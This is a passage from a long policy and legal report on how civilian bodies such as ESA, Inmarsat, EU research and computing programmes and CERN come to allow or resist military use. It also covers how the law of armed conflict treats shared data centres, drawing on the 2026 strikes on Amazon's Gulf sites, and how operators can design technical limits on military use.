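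## How charters, funding rules and laws come to allow military use

A company can change its own usage policy whenever it likes. Organisations founded by several states have their limits in a charter, and public programmes have theirs in law, so more people have to agree to change them. Even so, these limits may not prevent military use, because the people who apply a rule can reinterpret it, legislators can amend it, or the rule may never have covered the military.

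### How "exclusively peaceful" came to include defence

The European Space Agency (ESA), an organisation of 23 member states, develops satellites for science, navigation, weather forecasting and Earth observation. Its convention commits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Amending the convention requires every member's consent, and the members have kept that phrase but changed how they interpret it.

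Sarah Madden, a London space lawyer, explains in Parsonson's *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?* that the phrase has two possible readings. Peaceful can mean non-military, or it can mean non-aggressive, which allows defensive military work. ESA told Parsonson that it follows the broader reading because it interprets the phrase in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. ESA said this law prohibits "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace" but not dual-use work as such. It concludes that its convention leaves it free to develop security and defence technology for its members.

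The UN Charter already forbids every ESA member to commit aggression, which weakens this argument. On the broad reading, the clause rules out almost nothing that was not already illegal, and the word "exclusively" is superfluous. Other treaties don't settle the matter. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and then expressly bans military measures. A defender of ESA's reading can take this as proof that drafters who want to keep armies out say so explicitly. An opponent can reply that the treaty lists military measures as an example of what "peaceful purposes" already excludes.

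ESA's own practice is a better argument for the broad reading. Under the general law of treaties, how the parties have applied a treaty by common agreement counts towards its meaning. Madden says that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years but has used the broad reading for at least 20 years, and that its members have voted for programmes with defence elements. Galileo, which has an encrypted signal for governments, is an example.

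Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) gives a different history, in which ESA presented itself as purely civilian for 50 years and disavowed any link to defence until about a year before the vote. ESA's own statements support both accounts. It told Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" interpreted the phrase as they do now. But at the November 2025 ministerial meeting in Bremen, ESA (2025) announced a "clear mandate" to use space applications "for non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change.

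These accounts are consistent if the legal reading changed first, with little public notice, and the agency's declared mission changed years later. Koops defines creep as an unacknowledged change in what a system is for. That definition would then fit the two decades before Bremen better than Bremen in 2025, when ministers announced and funded the change.

The money goes to the European Resilience from Space programme. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, had proposed spending €1 billion, with €750 million for Earth observation and €250 million for navigation, according to Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence* (2025). Members approved about €1.35 billion, roughly 6% of a three-year budget of €22.3 billion. The programme will pool national, commercial and European satellites so that participating states get sharp images more often, and add navigation services from low orbit.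 A third part supports secure communications through IRIS², the satellite network the EU is planning as an alternative to Starlink. ESA also signed a letter of intent with Poland on a centre for security and dual-use work. In January 2026 it named the head of a new directorate whose task is to strengthen resilience "in line with the security and defence priorities" of its members and the EU.

The term "non-aggressive" limits the kind of war that ESA's work may support, but not how the work is used in that war. A state that lawfully defends itself may attack military objectives, so a satellite image that helps it choose targets serves a non-aggressive purpose. Members that want to keep ESA's satellites out of targeting would need a separate rule. The evidence so far concerns permission and funding, and none of these accounts describes an armed force using the new programme, which was still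 open to further contributions in 2026.

### Inmarsat in the Gulf War

The same dispute had already arisen over a working service. States founded Inmarsat in the 1970s to provide ships with satellite telephone and distress calls, and its convention required it to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members, although the United States had long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, while the Soviet Union had argued that it meant non-military.

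In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces used Inmarsat terminals on ships and on land. Inmarsat sold connections and could not tell what callers were doing, so it had to judge use by the type of user. Its lawyers took a position between the two readings and accepted use by forces acting under the authority of the UN Security Council, even in combat. The coalition met this test because the Council had authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait.

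Inmarsat's test was stricter than ESA's, since a state that fought in self-defence without a Security Council vote would have failed it. It also gave the decision to a body outside the organisation. Such a test would be unworkable for ESA in the situation its members fear most, a conflict with Russia, because Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council and could veto any authorisation to use European satellites against it.

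Inmarsat never had to refuse service to a member's armed forces during the Gulf War, and its peaceful-purposes clause soon mattered less. After Inmarsat became a private company in 1999, the treaty kept the principle, but governments and their armed forces became some of the company's most important customers. The founders had limited what Inmarsat could be used for, but the people who applied that limit also had to keep its largest users satisfied.

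### Research money for "civil applications"

The European Union loosened its rules by amending them, which leaves a clearer record. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, began in 2021 with a rule that research and innovation must have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Military research had a separate budget, the European Defence Fund. The civil rule applied to a project's aim, so a university could use Horizon money to develop a sensor that an army might later buy, as long as the project itself pursued a civilian use.

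In December 2025 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) created what its preamble calls a "targeted exception" to this rule. The exception covers only the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which supports start-ups and small companies. The European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025) contains the operative articles. They allow the Accelerator's ordinary support to include potential dual-use applications "while advancing civilian application use", and allow its scheme for expanding companies to go further and fund innovation in critical defence technologies.

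Only companies in the EU, in Ukraine or in certain closely associated countries can receive the defence money, and foreign-controlled ones need government-approved guarantees. The European Commission must monitor how the exception works. A university consortium applying for an ordinary Horizon grant still comes under the civil rule.

The same regulation went further with the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing infrastructure and digital services. It added support for dual-use projects to the programme's general aims. It also added defence to the list of public sectors, including health, education and transport, that the programme helps to use technologies such as supercomputing and AI.

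### Who may use Europe's AI factories

Part of this money goes to EuroHPC, a joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Its original regulation (Council of the EU, 2021) directed it to promote systems that meet "scientific, societal, environmental and industrial needs". *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026) added "security-use" needs to this list. The new text took effect on 20 January 2026 (European Commission, *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*, 2026).

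The amended regulation also covers the share of computing time that the EU will receive at new facilities called AI gigafactories. It requires EuroHPC's governing board to set specific rules for allocating that time to "projects and activities related to security". The Commission's first draft of July 2025, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414* (2025), mentioned security needs but did not require such rules. The member states' negotiators added the requirement.

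The regulation does not define "security", so the term could cover either protecting hospitals from hackers or planning a military operation. The preamble to the December regulation is more explicit and calls for gigafactories to become "key infrastructure" for expanding AI in defence technologies. A preamble explains what legislators wanted and can guide a court, but it does not give anyone a right to computing time.

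EuroHPC's existing AI factories are supercomputers equipped for AI, with support staff. Their legal basis is a 2024 amendment, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council paves way for the creation of AI gigafactories* (2026). From the start, the call for proposals listed "defence and aerospace" among the industries they would serve, EUbusiness reported. Under EuroHPC JU guidance, they are open to companies, universities, research institutes and public authorities, and defence is neither admitted nor excluded. Each call sets its own conditions.

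A defence company can therefore plausibly apply as an industrial user, but it is unclear whether an army can apply. Users also agree to acknowledge the computing time in their publications, report on their results and help publicise them. These duties suit open research better than secret military work.

Gigafactories are much larger. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) expected each to have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, against 25,000 in the largest AI factory, and to cost €3–5 billion. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, the participating states at least match it, and a consortium of companies pays for the rest. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to what they paid. Suppose the equipment costs €4 billion and consists of 100,000 chips, and the states match the EU exactly:

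| Who pays | Share | Amount | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17% | €680 million | 17,000 |
| Participating states | 17% | €680 million | 17,000 |
| Consortium | 66% | €2,640 million | 66,000 |

The board's rules on security projects apply only to the first row. States agree with EuroHPC on the terms for their own computing time, and the consortium sells the remainder. The regulation restricts the consortium's customers mainly by where they are based and who controls them, so it affects a Chinese company more than a European arms manufacturer. Entities governed by public law can use the EU's share free of charge, and these would include a defence ministry unless the board decides otherwise.

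Nobody can use an AI gigafactory yet. EuroHPC opened the competition for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to era.gv.at's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets two deadlines, the later on 4 February 2027. The law now allows defence users, at least through the consortium's share, but no military project is documented on either kind of facility.

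As one check on further change, the amended regulation requires a public body made up of the Commission and the states that paid for a gigafactory to approve any "significant change in the strategic purpose" beforehand. This would cover a consortium that turned a research facility into a military one, but it would cover a gradual rise in the number of defence customers, the kind of change Koops describes, only if somebody decided at what point the rise became significant.

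Parliament and the member states' ministers both had to agree to the research funding changes, but the ministers decided on the EuroHPC changes and Parliament could only give an opinion. Both procedures were public, so the changes were made openly, though many of the scientists who use the machines may never have heard of them.

### One flood map under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has, from the start, exempted AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private company (Article 2(3)). The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

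Recital 24 of the EU AI Act deals with systems that change use. In an invented example, a company sells software that outlines flood water in satellite images. A civil protection agency buys it, an army adapts it to find places where vehicles can cross a river, and the border police then borrow the army's version to spot people crossing at night.

| User | Does the AI Act apply? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
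| Civil protection agency | Yes | Few duties, because mapping water is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses |
| Army | Not to the army's use | Law of armed conflict, national military rules, the seller's contract |
| Border police | Yes, again | Duties for high-risk systems, plus data protection law |

The rules for the first stage could be stricter than they look. If the agency bought software to decide which flooded streets rescuers should go to first, that software would be a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting priorities for emergency services.

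At the second stage, the exemption covers the army's use, with or without changes to the software. The company still has to follow the Act for the copies it sells to civilians. If it made a version only for the army, the Act would not cover that version. The law of armed conflict would apply to any attack that relied on the map, but it lacks detailed requirements like the Act's for testing data, keeping logs and registering the system. The civil protection agency would have no right under the Act to learn that the army had adopted its software.

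The Act applies again as soon as somebody uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily. If the police used the army's software to detect people for border control, which is on the high-risk list, they would take on the duties of its maker because they had given it a new, high-risk purpose. Once the Act's high-risk rules take effect, they would have to assess the software's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and arrange for people to supervise it. Complying could be hard because the army, which is exempt, might have retrained the model on secret images, and the police can't document data that they are not allowed to see.

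The police could avoid these duties by describing their patrols as national security, since the exemption depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation. The EU's Court of Justice limited such claims in a 2020 case on phone records, ruling that a state can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Someone would still have to know about the border software to challenge it in court.

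The word "exclusively" gives shared systems some protection. A product sold for both military and civilian use must comply with the Act, although the army's use of it stays exempt. A joint platform thus faces more rules than a purely military one, which gives governments that want fewer rules a reason to buy a separate military version. Separate versions would make mission creep less likely, but the public would know less about the military product.

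The gap in the AI Act is intentional, unlike the one in the Danish DNA law. The Act regulates moves from military to civilian use, but it can't reveal or prevent mission creep from civilian to military use.

### Why CERN's rule has held

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had a stricter clause since 1954. Under Article II of its convention, it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. No later agreement or interpretation has allowed defensive work.

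CERN's clause is harder to get around than ESA's. ESA's clause requires its work to have peaceful purposes, and a government can describe almost any military purpose as peaceful. CERN's clause depends on whose requirements the work meets, so it rules out a detector that a defence ministry orders for its own needs, even if the ministry's intentions are defensive.

The duty to publish makes the clause easier to enforce and reduces the temptation to break it. An army gains little from a project whose results its enemies can read. A laboratory that must publish everything would struggle to hide a secret programme, because scientists elsewhere would notice if a group stopped publishing.

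The third reason, which lies outside the charters, is that ESA's work is more useful to armies than CERN's. Armies have little use for proton collisions, and the member states with nuclear weapons work on those weapons in their own laboratories. ESA's satellites produce images, positions and communications that every army needs. Amendment rules can't explain the difference, because both conventions require all members to accept an amendment. Both organisations are European, share most of their member states and faced the war in Ukraine. CERN responded by ending its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, and did not take up defence research.

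Two organisations are too few to separate the effect of the wording from that of demand. Demand probably matters more, since ESA's members came to badly want a military product that only ESA could supply, while CERN's clause has never faced such a request.

The clause keeps CERN from working for armies, but armies are free to use what CERN publishes. Defence ministries use the World Wide Web, which began at CERN and which the laboratory released to everyone in 1993. An AI developer with a similar duty to publish would have to release its model weights, which would stop it from working secretly for one army but let every army download its models. CERN's rule therefore suits an institution that wants to keep its staff out of military work better than one that wants to prevent military use of its products.

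### Whether civilian bodies should open to defence

Supporters of allowing military use point first to the military threat. The EU's December regulation cites Russia's war against Ukraine and the risk of a conventional attack on member states. Breaking Defense reports that European governments have also grown less sure of the United States, on which they depend for important military space services. According to Defence24, defence accounts for less than 15% of European space budgets, compared with about half worldwide.

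The second argument is that building everything twice would be expensive. Parsonson finds no other body that could do ESA's job. The French and German space agencies have the skills but act only for their own countries. The EU's space agency covers the whole Union but relies on ESA to develop its main programmes, and replacing that expertise would take years and a great deal of money. A second constellation of observation satellites would also photograph the same ground as the first.

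This argument is stronger for satellites than for computers. A constellation is of little use until it has enough satellites to pass over a place often, so sharing one saves a great deal. Computing is easier to divide, because a defence ministry that needs 5,000 chips can buy them and put them in its own building. Only training very large models requires tens of thousands of chips in one place, and a separate military gigafactory for that would cost billions.

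Parsonson fears that defence will crowd out exploration. ESA asked its members for €100 million for one Earth observation element of the resilience programme, and they pledged €166.63 million. For human and robotic exploration they pledged just over €2.9 billion, more than 20% below the €3.7 billion ESA had projected. These pledges show what governments preferred, but they don't show that defence took money from exploration. Exploration still received about €200 million more than in the previous period, though Parsonson notes that inflation cancels out the gain. The science programme is safer because every member has to contribute to it, and ministers raised its funding by 3.5% a year above inflation.

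A second objection concerns consent. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are militarily neutral and belong to ESA. Contributions to the resilience programme are voluntary, so they can decline to pay for it, but they can't opt out of belonging to an agency that now has a defence mandate. Neither can scientists who built their careers there on the older understanding of its purpose. If an enemy comes to regard the agency's ground stations as military, the neutral members would share the danger.

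Opponents can also point out that exceptions tend to grow, as Sweden's surveillance powers did. The EU's legislators called their 2025 measures "extraordinary", but by June 2026 the EU had launched a €100 million funding call to help defence companies expand, according to EUbusiness. The Horizon exception expires with the current budget period in 2027, so its supporters will have to argue for it again in the negotiations over the next one. ESA's reading of its convention has no expiry date, and its members never have to vote on it.

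## What military use means for the civilians who share a system

Civilians who share a system with armed forces may also share the risk of attack. A ship's crew can switch off its Automatic Identification System (AIS) when it endangers them, but a hospital cannot quickly move its systems out of a data centre, and it probably doesn't know who else uses the building. The law of armed conflict determines when an enemy may attack a shared data centre and how much weight the attacker must give to the other users' losses.

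### The test for a military objective

The law divides all objects into military objectives, which an armed force may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not, with no third category for dual-use objects. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), written by two law professors at the US Military Academy, explains that an object that meets the definition of a military objective loses its protection even if civilians still use it.

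Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must "make an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" means what an army does with the object now, and "purpose" means what it intends to do with it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the same test, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt. The contribution can be fairly small, but the advantage has to be concrete rather than merely possible. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

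Two more rules apply even when the target is a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for this comparison. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by choosing another weapon or target. The defending side must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. This can include keeping military work away from them.

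### One army among a thousand customers

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 servers and 1,000 customers: an army, two hospitals, a water company and 996 banks, shops and other businesses. The army rents 200 servers, or 1% of the total.

If an army uses 1% of a data centre's servers to pick targets from drone footage, the data centre makes an effective contribution to military action. The small share doesn't exempt it, because the definition of a military objective sets no minimum. The data centre makes no such contribution if the army uses those servers only for the personnel records of civilian staff who have nothing to do with fighting.

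Lawyers disagree about whether it matters that the army could move this work to another site. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that an attacker must assess the advantage of a strike without considering backups. The Lieber Institute thinks that a server might not be a military objective if the same information is stored elsewhere, because destroying it might bring too little advantage. Just Security argues that knocking out one of several sites usually still brings a definite advantage, but a limited one, which affects proportionality. This middle position seems the most workable, because moving work takes time and spare capacity. The attacker therefore gains something, but probably much less than if the army had nowhere else to go.

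When military and civilian servers share a building, the whole building can become a target under the dominant legal view, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026). Moffet and Travers (2026) take a more restrictive view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, so the attack may be indiscriminate, which the law forbids.

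The sharpest disagreement is over whether an attacker must count damage to the other 19,800 servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it must. In the American and Israeli view, as Just Security describes it, the building is one indivisible object, and damage to its civilian parts does not count separately.

| Expected result of bombing the building | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
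|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the civilian customers' servers | Does not count | Counts |
| A technician dies, or the blast damages a house nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Patients die because a hospital loses its records | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| People cannot open their banking app for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

If the army could switch to another site within an hour, this attack would be hard to justify under the ICRC's approach, because the attacker would destroy 19,800 civilian servers for a brief interruption. Under the American and Israeli approach, it could be lawful if the foreseeable deaths and the damage outside the building were not excessive. The ICRC's approach would also require the attacker to consider cutting off the army's servers by hacking, or hitting only the part of the building that houses them.

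The last row of the table would be less clear if the outage lasted weeks. Lawyers have not settled whether losing a service counts as harm when nobody is injured and nothing breaks. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) urges attackers to consider people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. But attackers can weigh only the effects they can foresee, and operators seldom publish which hospitals or water companies use a particular building.

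### Whether data and models are objects

The rules on attacks protect civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a teaching case from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes an armed force that corrupts or deletes its enemy's datasets, including essential civilian ones. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an object because it is intangible. On their reading, an army that wiped a country's land register without damaging a machine might not have attacked a civilian object. Opponents argue that losing such records can harm people more than losing a building.

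Classifying data as an object would also expose some of it to attack. UNIDIR points out that if military data in a shared data centre could be a military objective, an attacker might claim the right to destroy part of the building to reach the data.

A model's weights are a file, so the same disagreement applies to them. In practice, the computers matter more, because nobody can bomb every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic's Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the 2026 war with Iran, was trained partly at an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana with 500,000 chips. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that having trained a model in the past would not make such a site a target, but that currently training one for military operations could. Just Security also holds that past training is not enough.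 On this view, a university that once trained a model would not become a target just because an army later downloaded it.

Future military use is harder to judge. The Lieber Institute argues that a contract for the military use of particular equipment can be enough to show an army's intentions, and that unusually powerful computers may qualify as military targets before any army has used them. That reasoning could apply to a shared research supercomputer, though the two professors warn against presuming that any such site is a target. Just Security argues that a provider's contract with an armed force is not enough, because the particular building must serve the military or be certain to do so. The two positions are compatible if the contract names the equipment, but a general agreement, such as one between Amazon and the Pentagon, is poor evidence that a building in Dubai will serve the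 military.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the attack the first documented case of a military operation that deliberately targeted commercial data centres.

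The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that one can take over if another fails. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the attack impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A customer who had followed ordinary practice and kept a second copy in another UAE zone could therefore have lost access to both copies.

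Banks, payment platforms and food-delivery apps in the region failed. Amazon's services in the UAE were still disrupted on 11 March. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was still effectively offline, but most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

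Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for attacking the data centres. As Just Security quotes it, state television said the purpose was "to identify the role" that the centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The law requires an attacker to establish that role beforehand, so the statement, taken literally, describes an unlawful attack. The Intercept gives the purpose as highlighting that role, which would imply that Iran thought it already knew what the role was. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), Iran also alleged that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

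No public evidence supports the allegation. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but its rules require contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. Just Security reports no known exception for the Gulf sites. It says an army might have had more reason to run AI there than to store data, because nearby computers respond faster, but it found no report that any army did.

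Other data centres soon came under attack. According to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, including one said to have links to the Revolutionary Guards. On 11 March a missile hit another, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. That day the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centres, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres* cites reports of another drone attack on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

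### How lawyers judged the attacks

Moffet and Travers, who work on the law of war at Queen's University Belfast, consider Iran's attacks likely war crimes. They found no sign that the sites served a military purpose, and they think an attack on a shared site would probably have been unlawful too. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), the analyst Boulanin said the infrastructure was "very likely" purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful.

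Just Security is more cautious, arguing that the attacks were unlawful if no army was using the data centres or almost certain to do so. Otherwise, their legality would depend on what Iran knew, what advantage it expected and how much civilian harm it could foresee, none of which is public.

The stricter judgement seems more likely to be right. An attacker in doubt about a building has to presume that it is civilian, and Iran has published nothing that would overcome this presumption. An analysis published by Georgia Tech also suggests that Iran may have chosen these sites simply because they were easy to hit. Data centres are large, fragile and undefended, and other drones that got through hit airports and hotels.

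The same standard applies to the bombing in Tehran. Moffet and Travers found too little information to say whether the attacks were war crimes, but thought they risked being indiscriminate. A link between one site and the Revolutionary Guards would make it more plausible that the site was a military objective, but it would not show what the servers were doing.

Judged by the five questions from the opening section, Amazon's Gulf sites are not a documented case of mission creep, because no public evidence shows that their use changed. Their customers still suffered, because an enemy's suspicion was enough to put people in danger, as it was for the Syrian aid workers who feared the consequences of Palantir's partnership with the World Food Programme.

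### Proposals to clarify the law

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warned of this uncertainty before the attacks, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Most of them are AI and neuroscience researchers at Harvard, and Lushenko teaches at the U.S. Army War College. They fear that universities, companies and even individual researchers could become lawful targets if somebody builds their work into AI weapons.

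Proposed responses include treaties or international norms that define when models, data, computing platforms and personnel count as military objectives. These would set thresholds for shared use and legal boundaries for open-source contributions. Universities and companies would publish their own rules on military work, disclose military funding and affiliations, and separate civilian from military staff, models and infrastructure. Students and young researchers would do classified work only if they clearly chose to, and review boards like those for biosafety could examine projects.

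Existing law protects researchers better than the paper suggests. Article 52(2) concerns objects, whereas civilians lose their protection only while they directly participate in hostilities. Under the ICRC's interpretation, which Hickey and colleagues summarise, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm or injure protected people, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against another. Publishing a general vision model meets neither of the last two conditions. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model during a campaign comes much closer to direct participation.

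A numerical threshold would be a poor fit for a test that depends on circumstances. If a data centre became a military objective only above 10% military use, an army could rent 9% and use the other customers as protection. SMEX goes further and argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, and that governments, operators and tenants must take precautions. That rule would be simple and would have covered the Gulf sites, but it would also protect a data centre used only to select targets, so an enemy would have little reason to obey it.

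A treaty is also unlikely soon, since the states that attacked data centres in 2026 have not even joined the protocol that contains the existing definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a standing forum to a fixed treaty for testing military AI because the technology changes so fast, and that argument applies here as well.

Their proposal is stronger if it focuses on the disputed rules. States could agree that an attacker must count other customers' servers and data, and say how backups affect the military advantage, without deciding in advance which buildings are targets. They have begun to discuss such matters. In July 2026 the ICRC asked states to use a new UN forum to build a common understanding of the risks of military reliance on technology companies. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced wider guidance on respecting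 the law of war, ahead of a conference in Jordan in December.

### Who bears the risk

When an armed force moves work into a commercial data centre, it chooses the site and the provider accepts the contract. The other tenants and their customers usually have no part in the decision. A depositor in Dubai picks a bank, the bank picks Amazon, and neither can find out whether an army has rented servers in the same building. Even the provider may not know what the army does there. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried about being unable to tell how the Israeli military used their cloud.

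The risk also crosses borders, because a cloud provider can run an army's work in a country that is not at war. UNIDIR warns that an enemy might attack sites far from the fighting as a result. In the Gulf, if the Pentagon followed its own storage rule, people lost services because they shared a supplier with the American military, perhaps without sharing a building with it.

Technical staff are at risk as well. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that Iran marked the regional headquarters and engineering offices of many AI companies as valuable targets. Most people who work there have no part in military contracts.

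### What operators do about it

The clearest remedy is to keep military work in separate buildings. Moffet and Travers consider this a duty of states and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. The ICRC asks for physical or technical separation "to the extent feasible". South Korea runs its own defence data centre, and the large American providers sell the Pentagon access to cloud regions that no civilian customer uses. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres that armed forces can place away from civilian sites.

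The main obstacle to separating military from civilian work is feasibility. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, write that many companies cannot currently do it, for instance when a government buys an ordinary commercial product. Israel says that commercial clouds give it computing power that state-owned data centres could not. Where separation is impossible, Just Security suggests that armies at least stay out of data centres that hold critical civilian data, such as health and banking records.

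Many providers separate customers only in software, through access controls and virtual machines. This keeps one customer from reading another's files, but it doesn't protect them from a drone strike, because they all depend on the same building, power supply and cooling.

Separate buildings also concentrate the danger on the people who live near them. Kalpouzos considers any data centre that supports the Pentagon's main cloud contract a lawful target, so its neighbours take on a risk that the provider's other customers no longer bear. The neighbours seldom get a say, and providers keep many of the locations secret.

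Disclosure involves a similar trade-off. A hospital could use a list of shared buildings to avoid them, but an enemy could use the same list to choose targets. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell potential enemies that their facilities are civilian and what harm an attack would do, since an attacker has to consider this information. They also suggest labelling military workloads so that operators can tell them apart from civilian ones. None of these accounts describes a provider that tells its ordinary customers which buildings also host military work.

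The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a machine-readable version of the red cross symbol that would mark the systems of hospitals and certain aid organisations as protected. A prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. The emblem could warn off a hacker who respects the law, but it would not settle the legal status of a building that a hospital shares with an army.

Amazon responded in the Gulf mainly by moving customers out. It advised them early on to copy their data to other regions, and by September it was telling them to leave the damaged sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The UAE was considering putting data centres underground.

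## Technical limits on military use

Operators of a shared system can try to limit military use through its design. Some limits remove the ability by denying would-be military users the data, precision or time they need. Others withdraw only permission, leaving the means available to anyone who ignores the rule or has the power to change it. A limit withdraws only permission if military use could begin the day after the person in charge decided to allow it.

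Many technical limits stop outsiders from using a system for military purposes but leave its operator able to do so. For example, six coastal states might jointly run a fisheries-monitoring system that collects AIS signals and radar images and uses a model to mark the vessels. Inspectors, coast guards, researchers and conservation groups use the results to find illegal fishing. A navy could want to use the same system to find boats to sink.

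| Limit | In the fisheries system | What it takes away | Who could undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting or keeping data | Deletes boats' tracks after 30 days | The ability to study older movements | Nobody, for deleted tracks; the operator can keep new ones from tomorrow |
| Publishing late or coarsely | The public map runs 72 hours behind | Outsiders' ability to follow a moving boat | The operator, within hours, because it holds the live data |
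| Giving only answers | Reports how many unidentified vessels are in a reserve | The ability to see single boats, if the operator also restricts the questions | The operator, by opening the database |
| Separate copies | Each state holds data on its own waters | The ability to search a neighbour's waters | The states that hold the copies, once they have matched their formats |
| Stated purpose, with logs | Users give a reason before each search | Only the permission | Any user, by giving a false reason |
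| Limits by area | No detection outside the six states' waters | The ability to search elsewhere | The operator, within hours |
| Limits in the model | The detector has no category for warships | The ability to pick out warships, until someone retrains it | The operator, or anyone at all if the weights are public |

### Data that nobody holds

Deleting old tracking data limits what can be handed over to a military. If a fisheries system kept vessel tracks for one month instead of ten years, a navy that gained control of it would get only one month of past movements.

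Deleting records after 30 days would hinder researchers and prosecutors. *Public Apparent Fishing Effort Dataset Updated*, from Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps fishing from AIS signals, describes about 695 million hours of fishing by ships with more than 192,000 identity numbers. The nonprofit could not have built this dataset from 30 days of records. Inspectors would also lose the records showing that a captain enters the same reserve every spring. Deletion also protects nobody if someone else has recorded the same signals, and anyone with a receiver can record AIS.

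Fingerprints are easier to protect this way because people don't broadcast them. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a policy on biometrics in August 2019. When it uses fingerprints to check who is entitled to aid, it stores each one on a card that the recipient keeps, and it holds no central copy. At each distribution, a reader compares the person's finger with the card. An army that seized the office would find no fingerprints there and would have to collect the cards one by one. The Red Cross couldn't quickly build a database either, because it would have to call everyone back.

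Because the rule leaves staff with no central list to search, they can't easily tell when one person has registered under two names. The rule would therefore have been less useful to the World Food Programme in Yemen, which wanted biometrics to stop the diversion of food. Anyone who loses a card also has to register again.

The evidence that the rule works is indirect. In January 2022 the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had broken into servers with personal data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families. Hackers who break into a server cannot get a fingerprint that is stored only on a card its owner carries. There is no public account of an army trying to get the fingerprints and failing, which would be a direct test.

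### What a delay hides

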